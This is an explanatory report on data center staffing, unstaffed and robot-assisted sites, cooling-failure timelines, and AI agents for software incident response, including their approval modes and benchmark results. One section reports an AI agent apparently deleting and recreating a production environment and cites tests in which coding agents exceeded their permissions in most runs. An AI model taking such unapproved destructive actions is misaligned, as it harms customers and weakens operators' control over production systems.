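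At another site, security guards watched the alarms and phoned for technicians, who came in only two or three days a week for maintenance. The owner relied on spare equipment to last until someone arrived.

Uptime found too few staff at only 7% of the data centers it assessed, but inadequate qualifications at twice as many. These results date from 2015 or earlier and cover only sites that sought an assessment. They still suggest that a rule about headcount alone would miss the more common problem of underqualified staff.

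Uptime has since added a test of individual staff to its Management and Operations assessment. Managers can use the results to find gaps in each person's skills and plan training, according to APMdigest's *Uptime launches enhanced M&O stamp approval*. Uptime also sells training, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

A test of readiness for manual takeover should include doing the job. Mission Critical's *Matching facilities management organizations to the facility's design* recommends performance-based training, in which the trainer first decides what the trainee must be able to do and how well, then designs lessons to meet that standard. A general certificate can't replace this training because it doesn't cover the valves, panels and restart limits of a particular plant.

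### Who is hard to find, and who leaves

Hiring has become harder. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of owners and operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, a statistically significant rise. A third had trouble keeping staff, mostly because competitors hired them away.

Skills gaps are most common in the jobs that matter most in a cooling or power failure. In 2026, 38% of respondents reported a skills gap in electrical work, 38% among junior and mid-level operations staff, 35% in operations management and 34% in mechanical work. The electrical figure was 25% in 2023, and the construction of very large AI data centers probably contributed to the rise.

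Junior staff are also the quickest to leave. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 57% of owners and operators put junior and mid-level operations staff among the roles with the highest turnover. Operations managers came next, at 30%. In the past year, 55% of respondents had increased their spending on salaries. This increase doesn't show how much pay rose per person, because about a third had also hired more people than before.

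Staff who leave late in their careers are harder to replace. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) compares enterprises, which run data centers for their own use, with colocation companies, which rent out space for other firms' servers. Among enterprises that had lost staff, 35% said the leavers had typically worked there for at least five years, compared with 14% of colocation companies. Weinschenk (2025), in *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*, thinks many of these people are retiring. About 40% of owners and operators said that at most a tenth of their staff were under 30, so some sites have few young people to replace them.

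Mentoring should pass on some of what the veterans know, but the share of enterprises offering it to new employees fell by 12 percentage points in a year. Weinschenk suggests that this may be because the veterans who would have been mentors have left. Colocation companies offered more mentoring than before and still had high junior turnover.

Data center owners may have caused part of the shortage themselves. Uptime Institute's *Staff shortage* (2019) found that about three-quarters of respondents blamed understaffing at their sites on budgets or management, in both 2011 and 2018. Slightly more than a fifth blamed a lack of qualified candidates. The labor market has tightened since, and newer surveys ask a different question, so this doesn't prove that owners could fill their vacancies today by paying more. But recruitment still looks narrow. In 2025, half of owners and operators named universities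 as a leading source of new staff and only 13% named trade schools, although many of the missing skills are electrical and mechanical.

### Does automation fill the gap or widen it?

If a site can't fill a post, the realistic alternative to automation may be a tired operator on overtime or nobody. An AI controller can adjust the plant every five minutes on every shift, which could let experienced people spend more of their time on faults and training. In a survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 51% of owners and operators expected AI to make staff more productive.

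AI cooling control doesn't by itself reduce the number of people a site needs overnight. Overnight posts exist mainly for emergencies, and the work AI takes over is mostly routine. Even if it saves each operator two hours a shift, someone still has to be there for the whole shift. The owner saves a salary only by cutting a post, which leaves fewer people to respond when the cooling fails.

Cutting junior posts would also reduce the supply of experienced operators later. Suppose a company hires ten juniors, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and an operator needs five years to learn to lead a manual takeover. About three of the ten will stay long enough (10 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3). If the company hires only five because AI does some of the work, it will end up with one or two. The shortage won't be visible at first, because the veterans will still be there.

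In the same example, if a tenth of operators left each year instead of a fifth, ten hires would leave about six experienced operators, nearly as many as 20 hires at the old rate. Automation could reduce departures if it made the job more interesting, or increase them if it left juniors watching a screen. The Uptime surveys don't compare hiring or turnover at sites with and without AI control, so they can't show which is happening.

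Owners can invest in both people and software, and many plan to. In the survey for the 2026 outage analysis by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% of respondents said they would increase investment in training and staffing that year to improve resilience, and 42% said the same of automation and controls. The survey didn't include a question on whether the training money would go to junior operators learning to run the plant or to managers learning to use the software, which would matter a good deal.

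## Can a data center run with no one inside?

A small data center can run with no one inside if its customers can tolerate automatic shutdowns. The evidence is much weaker for large sites with chiller plants, which need frequent maintenance. If cooling fails at a site with no staff, the site will usually overheat before a technician can get there, so its safety depends on shutting down the servers automatically.

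### Edge sites, empty nights and remote centers

Small sites have the strongest reason to run without staff. Keeping two operators on site around the clock takes about ten people, whether the building draws 2 MW or 100 MW. EdgeConneX builds small "edge" data centers close to their users. "We have 2MW sites, not 100MW behemoths," its chief information officer, Lance Devin, told DCD, adding that the company couldn't afford three engineers, 17 security staff and two maintenance staff at each. That would be 440 people across 20 sites.

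Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Up the Lights Out Data Center* reports that EdgeConneX ran 20 of its 24 sites unstaffed in about 2015. A typical site was 2 to 4 MW. One operations center in Santa Clara, California, managed them all and could control their generators and backup batteries remotely. When a site needed hands-on work, Salute sent a technician from its network across the 50 US states.

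Larger sites may have operators only during the day. Security guards may still be in the building at night, but if they can't restart a chiller, no one on site can take over manually, just as at an unstaffed edge site.

Remote operations centers can also oversee staffed sites. The center monitors alarms and trends, and people in the building do the physical work. During Google's 2026 failure in the Netherlands, remote monitoring detected high temperatures within eight minutes, but staff at the site had to turn the pump switches.

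NTT Facilities remotely monitors roughly 200,000 power and cooling units in about 9,500 telecom buildings around the clock, according to MLIT's *全国各地へ面的に広がる日本の通信インフラの保守、機能継続*, a Japanese government page about a maintenance award. With only about 21 units on average, each building is far simpler than a large chiller plant.

### What replaces the people

An unstaffed site needs enough spare equipment to keep running after something breaks until a technician next visits. Remote operators must be able to start the standby machines, and they need cameras and leak sensors to detect some of the problems a person would notice walking around the plant. Technicians still have to visit on a schedule to change filters, clear strainers and test generators.

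Those visits take a lot of organizing when the sites are far apart. In DCD's *The robotic Edge*, Scott Willis, chief executive of the edge operator DartPoints, expected to need a regional structure and perhaps another company's technicians. He thought DartPoints could effectively become a logistics company.

The last requirement is software that can move the work to another site. Many of EdgeConneX's early sites stored copies of popular videos for Netflix and YouTube. If one went down, viewers might get a slower stream from a site farther away. Data Center Frontier warned that the unstaffed model wouldn't suit many local businesses, which need hands-on service from trained staff.

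Few companies had followed EdgeConneX at that point. AOL announced a small unattended data center in 2011, but it doesn't seem to have gone beyond a pilot. *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea* (Monsanto, 2025) quotes an expert who warned that leaving a data center unattended around the clock "could be very dangerous".

### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft tested a data center that nobody could visit. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel cylinder in 117 feet (36 meters) of water off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The cylinder held 864 servers in 12 racks, drew 240 kW and contained dry nitrogen instead of air. Nobody touched the servers for 25 months and eight days.

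The team had also run 135 servers from the same second-hand batch on land, with the same tasks, and maintained neither group. Eight servers failed on land (5.9%), compared with six of 855 underwater (0.7%). The published accounts don't explain why this comparison covers 855 servers rather than all 864. Microsoft put the underwater failure rate at one-eighth of the rate on land. With so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to one-twentieth, but the difference is too large to be chance.

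The cause is less clear. The team suspected the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into components. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Another Microsoft team offers some support for the second explanation. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, report that technicians who move fiber-optic cables to reach a part can disrupt traffic in the cables they touch.

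Natick shows that servers can do well without people, but a chiller plant is harder to leave unattended. When a Natick server failed, the team could leave it off and lose about 0.1% of the computing capacity. Suppose a plant needs three of its four chillers, so losing two would affect the whole building, and each chiller fails once every two years on average. After one fails, the chance of losing another before the repair is about 0.4% if the repair takes a day, but about 12% if it waits a month for a scheduled visit.

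Cold seawater also carried away Natick's heat, so the facility had no cooling towers to clean or drain. It was about 1/400 the size of a 100 MW data center.

Microsoft has since ended the project and isn't building any more underwater data centers. "My team worked on it, and it worked," says Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's data center division, in DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* said it was never really a feasible option for businesses. Raising the cylinder took a full day and required unusually calm seas. However, the Chinese company Highlander placed a commercial underwater data center off Hainan in 2023.

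### A cooling failure two hours from help

Consider an unstaffed site with 1 MW of air-cooled servers and the 50 cubic meter water tank from the earlier ride-through example, which provides about 21 minutes of cooling. At 2 a.m. the chillers stop and fail to restart automatically, though the pumps and fans keep running. The nearest technician is two hours away. The times here are invented, except that the restart takes about as long as each one did in Sydney:

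| Event | Time since the chillers stopped |
|---|---|
| The remote operator has confirmed the fault and called the technician | 10 min |
| The tank runs out of cold water | 21 min |
| The technician arrives | 2 h 10 min |
| The technician has got in and found the fault | 2 h 25 min |
| The first chiller is running | 2 h 37 min |

The technician arrives almost two hours too late. Hiring someone closer wouldn't solve the problem, because the other steps alone take 37 minutes. A tank to cover the whole wait would have to hold about 370 cubic meters of water, more than seven times as much.

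Reducing the heat works much better. Suppose software moves or shuts down nine-tenths of the load five minutes after the chillers stop. The tank then has enough cooling left for 16 minutes at full load, or 160 minutes at a tenth of the load. In total, the site can last 2 hours and 45 minutes, just long enough for the technician to restart a chiller. If the software waits ten minutes instead of five, the site can last only two hours.

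When cooling fails, a person is unlikely to decide quickly enough whether to shut down the servers, as Google's two cooling failures showed. An unstaffed site should therefore shut them down by a fixed local rule, such as a water temperature limit, that works even without a network link. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent a single faulty sensor from shutting down the site.

The controls should try to restart the cooling first, but the attempt needs a time limit, or the site may use up its cold water while the restarts fail.

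Shutdown is harder to arrange when the servers belong to someone else. EdgeConneX manages the power and cooling at its sites, while its customers control their own hardware. A company in that position may see the water warming but be unable to shut the servers down cleanly, so it needs to agree with its customers on a temperature limit and connect its alarm to their software.

If the pumps stop too, liquid-cooled servers may have to slow down before even a technician already in the building could help.

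### When many sites fail together

A few technicians can look after many sites if the sites fail at different times. Suppose 24 sites share three technicians, and each site needs two urgent visits a year, each taking six hours including travel. If the failures are independent, all three technicians will be busy at once for only about three minutes a year.

Now suppose a heat wave stops the cooling at eight of the sites on the same afternoon. Each site is two hours from the next, and each repair takes an hour. The technicians reach three sites after two hours, another three after five, and the last two after eight. Microsoft's three-person team in Sydney faced a smaller version of this problem.

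*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) raises the same problem for repair robots in space, where sending a person is the last resort. If each of four robots is available 95% of the time and any two are enough, the site has enough robots 99.95% of the time. The paper calls this figure optimistic because the robots may share software, power, rails and tool storage. For example, if a shared fault disabled all four 1% of the time, the hours without enough robots would rise from about four a year to about 92.

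Software faults can spread quickly because owners like their sites to be identical. An EdgeConneX executive boasted that visitors wouldn't notice a difference between its Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City sites. The similarity helps a technician who is new to one of them, but a bad update could disable the cooling at both. Updating a few sites first, and waiting before updating the rest, would limit the damage.

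A network failure can leave the operations center unable to see or control any of its sites. EdgeConneX had another company, INOC, as a backup for its operations center in Santa Clara. That would help if the center lost its connection, but not if the sites lost theirs. Local fallback should keep the plants running, although technicians might have to visit sites that are working normally just to confirm that they are.

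Moving the work elsewhere also becomes harder when several sites fail. Suppose ten equal sites each use 80% of their capacity. If two fail, the other eight have exactly enough spare capacity to take on the displaced work. If three fail, about 40% of the displaced work cannot be moved. In a heat wave, the extra load would also heat up the surviving sites when their cooling is already strained.

### What robots can do in 2026

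In 2021, Gartner predicted that half of cloud data centers would deploy advanced robots with AI by 2025. That now looks far too optimistic. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (January 2026) still forecast that robots for patrol and sensing would move into live facilities over the next one to two years, and that robots for basic hands-on work were two to four years away.

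Patrol and inspection are the main routine uses of robots in data centers so far. Fortune (2026) describes robot dogs that patrol data centers and reports that customers also want them for industrial inspections, which could help managers spot leaks. NTT Data, a Japanese technology company, tested a wheeled robot in Tokyo from August to November 2022. The robot carried a camera, microphone, thermal camera and odor sensor, and replaced one to two hours of inspection work a day, according to DCD's *NTT Data conducts data center robot trial*. The company planned to use it at all 15 of its Japanese data centers.

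Digital Today's *Ugo mini robot for AI data centre inspections* reports that NTT Data has since cut its daily inspection time by about half. The robots also let it respond remotely to problems at night, when fewer staff are present. At another data center, robots from the same manufacturer, Ugo, handled 75% of the inspection items in one electrical and mechanical room, and people still had to inspect the rest. These figures come from the companies themselves.

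Robots that replace parts are mostly still in trials. Google has tested them for handling hard drives, according to DCD's *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Hong and colleagues built one prototype that unplugs and reinserts transceivers, the small modules that connect fiber-optic cables to network equipment, and another that cleans them. Together they do the job in a few minutes, while a technician's repair usually takes days from start to finish. If the cleaning robot can't get a part clean enough, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues think a fully self-maintaining data center is "many years away".

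Switch, a US data center company, announced security robots in 2020 and planned a separate business for them, but later quietly removed references to the robots from its website.

None of these robots repairs pumps or chillers. In the nearer term, a remote operator might use one to press a button or pull a lever, which Data Center Frontier lists among the more realistic uses. It could perhaps have turned the pump switches in the Netherlands. But if the owner knows in advance which switches matter, connecting them to a separate remote control would probably be cheaper and more reliable.

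### Experts in faults, strangers to the site

Remote centers could make operators better at handling rare faults. Suppose each site has a cooling failure that requires manual takeover once every 20 years, and an operator is on shift a fifth of the time. That operator would face such a failure about once every 100 years at a single site, but about once every four years at a center that covers 24 sites. Operators at the center could also learn from the failures their colleagues handled.

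However, the center's staff see the plant mostly through its sensors and cameras. They may not know that one valve sticks or that a gauge reads two degrees high, and the person sent to the site may not know either. Uptime Institute expects edge sites to rely on people with little specialized training, whose main skill will be following directions from remote experts. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric has suggested hiring security guards with basic mechanical skills and guiding them through repairs by video call. DCD describes this as a way to "de-skill" data centers, either to save money or because skilled staff are hard to find.

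Guided repair works as long as the expert understands the plant's condition correctly and the call stays connected. A network failure that cuts off the site would end both the call and the expert's access to sensor readings. Printed instructions would help the guard with a simple task, such as switching a pump to manual, but the guard would struggle to diagnose an unfamiliar fault alone.

The center may also lose hands-on experience over time. Its first operators probably learned by running plants in person, but their replacements might never have started a chiller. Sending the replacements on maintenance visits would give them some of that experience and teach them about individual sites. If ten operators each made one visit a month, each of the 24 sites would get five visits a year from someone who might later have to guide a repair there.

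## What happens to engineers' skills when AI agents handle incidents?

A site reliability engineer (SRE) keeps large software services running and responds when they fail. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now offer AI agents that do part of this work, mostly searching for the cause of a failure. Engineers who rely on them will probably get less practice at diagnosis, but nobody seems to have compared how well engineers handle outages with and without an agent. The closest study tested programmers learning a new tool. SREs have one big advantage over facility operators because they can break a copy of their system for practice as often as they like.

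### From the first alert to the written review

Monitoring software usually raises the first alarm. The engineer on call checks whether the problem is real and how many customers it affects, then tries to limit the damage before knowing the cause, for example by sending traffic to another data center. Engineers then look for the cause and fix it. Later, the team writes a review of what happened and what to change.

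Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *SRE-Marathon* that many alerts are noise or duplicates. They cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of the most serious incidents. Engineers can often end such an incident by undoing the latest change, but they can't fix a broken chiller that way.

When cooling fails, the building depends on this work because moving or stopping software quickly can make the remaining cold water last until a technician arrives. A mistake can also spread the failure, as it did when Google misrouted traffic in London. Servers can take much longer to recover than the chillers, as they did in Sydney, so the outage can continue after an operator restores the cooling.

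### What the agents do and who approves it

AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, can start automatically when an alarm or ticket comes in. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, it first checks whether the incident belongs to an investigation already under way, typically looking back 20 minutes. It then compares logs with recent code changes, posts its findings in the team's chat and suggests a repair.

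The agent can also carry out the repair. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation and the steps to reverse it, and "nothing runs until you approve". Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on trial, explains that each approval gives the agent temporary credentials for that operation alone. After the repair, the agent checks whether the problem is gone.

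Microsoft has loosened the approval rule for its Azure SRE Agent over the past year. In October 2025, it promised that by default the agent would never change a customer's Azure resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026, according to Microsoft, incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a type of incident, still started in Review mode, where a person approves each proposal. By June, Microsoft had changed the default for these plans to Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards.

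As of late October 2026, Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents, but customers have to select it themselves. The agent's overall default is still Review, but it applies only to plans without their own mode. Review mode covers only infrastructure commands, so the agent can send emails or query outside data without asking unless the customer adds a rule against it.

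Google's equivalent, Gemini Cloud Assist, does less by itself. Google Cloud describes it as a "user-guided site reliability engineer". It recommends fixes and can pass the case and its findings to Google's support staff, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations*. Devicebase's *Model Context Protocol support* (2026) reports that since April 2026, some customers have had a preview version that starts investigating when an alert fires but makes no changes.

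Two Google SREs have published a workflow in which an agent has broad read access but a person approves every change to production. Lee (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* that the incident in their account was simulated. NeuBird, which published Lee's article, sells AI agents for incident response.

Approval protects a service only if the person approving can judge the proposal. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent for two to four weeks, then let it act alone in situations where they always approve its proposals. Engineers may always approve because the agent is reliable, or because they are tired and have stopped reading. A team could tell the difference by sometimes asking the approver to explain why the repair should work without consulting the agent's summary.

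### How well agents do when researchers break things

Researchers test incident agents by deliberately putting faults into software. Two early benchmarks had fairly lenient criteria. AIOpsLab counted a repair as successful if every service was running afterwards, and OpenRCA tested only whether agents could identify the cause of recorded failures.

Newer tests ask for more. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* still uses recorded failures, but the agent has to name all the components responsible. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, set 90 problems on live systems with background noise. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, check whether a repair lasts and whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. Tian and colleagues let the faults pile up. The best published results vary with the task:

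| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name every component behind a recorded failure | 56.2% |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a fault in a live system | 72.6% of diagnoses, 78.5% of repairs |
| Incident-Arena | Make a safe repair that survives a restart | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 41.3 points out of 100 |

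Scores are rising quickly. The best result on ITBench-AA was 47% in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and had reached 56.2% by late November. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios on the original version of the benchmark, which was scored differently.

Fu and colleagues tested agents on 20 tasks in realistic business software, including an online shop and a chat service, and allowed an hour for each attempt. Across 3,000 attempts, agents typically took their first correct step after 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the attempts with usable records, agents made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of work was still clearing. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept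 making changes and spoiled its own repair.

An operator can make the same mistake by restarting a chiller and leaving before the water temperature starts to fall. Raising the agents' reasoning setting from lowest to highest didn't fix the problem. It increased the average pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost. Stronger models have come out since the test, so the 64.3% figure is probably out of date.

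Fu and colleagues also cite a rare comparison of automated systems with people, a July 2026 benchmark of database failures. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. That gap may not apply to other kinds of software, but it is a good reason to keep people who can still make repairs.

The test by Tian and colleagues looks most like a cooling failure, because faults overlap and nobody tells the agent what is wrong. About six faults were active at a time, and each lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it. No agent repaired more than 2.4% of them in time. A simple set of rules with no language model came second overall, with 33.5 points. But the researchers used cheap models on a budget of under $8 a run and let them act only every two minutes, so the best models would presumably do better.

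One agent repaired 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, but none when it faced about 60. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not fully explain the difference. An overheating data hall could cause a similar pile-up as its servers fail one after another. An agent that sees only the software might treat each failure as a separate fault and restart the servers, which would add heat.

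### Results from live use

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. When one alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took less than 14 minutes to post a diagnosis, the evidence against other explanations and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read this and typed a one-sentence decision. Most of the agent's work is fairly safe because 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

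AWS reports that the online Western Governors University used the agent to resolve a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. AWS also says that customers and partners in the preview reported cutting repair times by up to 75%.

Amazon sells the agent and chose these examples. The two hours are also an estimate of what would have happened without it, and "up to" describes the best case. A fairer test would randomly assign incidents to engineers with and without the agent, and count wrong diagnoses as well as minutes. The time saved may well be real, since software can search many logs at once, but it doesn't measure whether the engineer could have found the fault alone.

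### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook and its sister services went offline for about six hours. According to a review by Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the network between its data centers, and the command disconnected all of them. A bug kept an auditing tool from blocking the command.

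Another automatic protection then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, stopped advertising themselves to the rest of the internet because they could no longer reach the data centers. This response made sense for one bad connection, but every connection was down, so customers could not find Facebook.

Engineers couldn't fix the fault remotely because both their normal access and the separate backup network were down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent people to the data centers, but security measures slowed them down. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were designed to be hard to alter even with physical access.

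The engineers couldn't switch everything back on at once either. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring it suddenly could have endangered the electrical systems. The cooling plants would have had to handle the same jump in load.

The engineers had learned to bring services back gradually in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a whole data center or region offline. Janardhan credited the drills with helping the recovery. But the company had never rehearsed losing the network between all its data centers, so the engineers had practiced only the last part of the recovery, bringing services back.

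### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's outage of October 2025 started in the automation that keeps its DNS records up to date. According to the company's summary, two copies of a program were updating the Northern Virginia address of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the empty record mentioned earlier.

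Engineers identified DNS as the source after about 50 minutes. They restored the records by hand, and all the addresses were back 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

The consequences took up most of the remaining 11 hours or so. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its connection to many of them, and the backlog overwhelmed it when it tried to reconnect. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines. An AI agent that relied on written procedures would also have had none to follow, and one that needed the failed services might not have been running.

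Amazon then turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the bug. It could do this because people still knew how to manage the records themselves, a skill that would be easy to lose after years of successful automation.

### Has an AI agent caused a cloud outage?

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro change a system, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment.

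Amazon disputed this account. It blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one region in China. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second AI-related incident had affected its cloud business. It has since required a colleague's review before staff can access production systems.

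Both accounts of the December incident can be true. The permissions let the tool delete the environment, but the tool may also have made a choice an experienced engineer would have rejected. This kind of overreach isn't rare in tests. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents with vague instructions went beyond what they were allowed to do in 56 to 68% of runs.

This failure was much smaller than Amazon's in October, which the company traced to conventional automation. But as with cooling, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, and a company may blame "permissions" in its review without mentioning that an AI agent was using them.

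### What juniors learn on call

Somarouthu describes good triage as knowing "which five of five hundred questions to ask first". Junior engineers learn this partly by asking the wrong questions and by watching a senior colleague ask better ones. If they start from the agent's finished diagnosis, they miss most of that practice. Amazon's agent reviews its past investigations to improve later ones, so the product now accumulates some of the experience that the team used to gain.

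Suppose a team of eight handles 200 incidents a year, or 25 each. If an agent resolves 80% of them, each engineer handles only five, and those five are the ones the agent couldn't solve. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in the 1980s.

The best recent evidence is a randomized trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

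Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the result runs against its commercial interest. But the study tested learning something new over about an hour, so it can't show whether an experienced SRE loses an old skill over several years. No one in the study had to deal with a failing service, either. The effect seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who had it write or fix the code, but these groups were small and the engineers chose for themselves how to use it.

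An agent could therefore help junior engineers learn if the team used it differently. For example, during an ordinary daytime incident, an engineer could write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's. Hardly anyone would accept that delay at 2 a.m. with customers offline.

### Practicing on a copy

Software teams can make up for lost practice more easily than facility teams can. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, every attempt started with a fresh copy of the whole system on one rented cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. To test AI, Tian and colleagues built a catalog of 700 faults that they can inject on a repeatable schedule. A company could put a junior engineer in the agent's place, and if the engineer made things worse, the team could delete the copy and start again.

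A chiller plant has no exact copy for drills, since even a good simulator leaves out part of the real plant. After a drill on the real equipment, the plant can take hours to return to its starting condition.

Copies of software have limits too. Amazon's server management system collapsed because so many machines tried to reconnect at once, which wouldn't have happened to a copy on one rented computer. Companies therefore also run exercises on their real systems. Google has run one called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) since 2006. Its teams cause real failures under controlled conditions and simulate others, such as an earthquake that cuts off headquarters, so staff elsewhere have to manage without the usual experts. Some teams also replay old outages as a role-playing game, in which one engineer describes the symptoms and another has to find the cause.

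These exercises keep people in practice at tasks an agent might otherwise do for them, such as deciding which symptom to investigate first. They would test skill better if the team sometimes turned the agent off. No company seems to have published results from such tests, so it is unclear how often engineers would need to practice.

DiRT also covers the buildings. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, described an exercise in 2012 in which a data center on backup generators needed emergency money for more diesel. Someone offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card because the staff couldn't find the approval process, a problem that testing a copy of the software would not have revealed.
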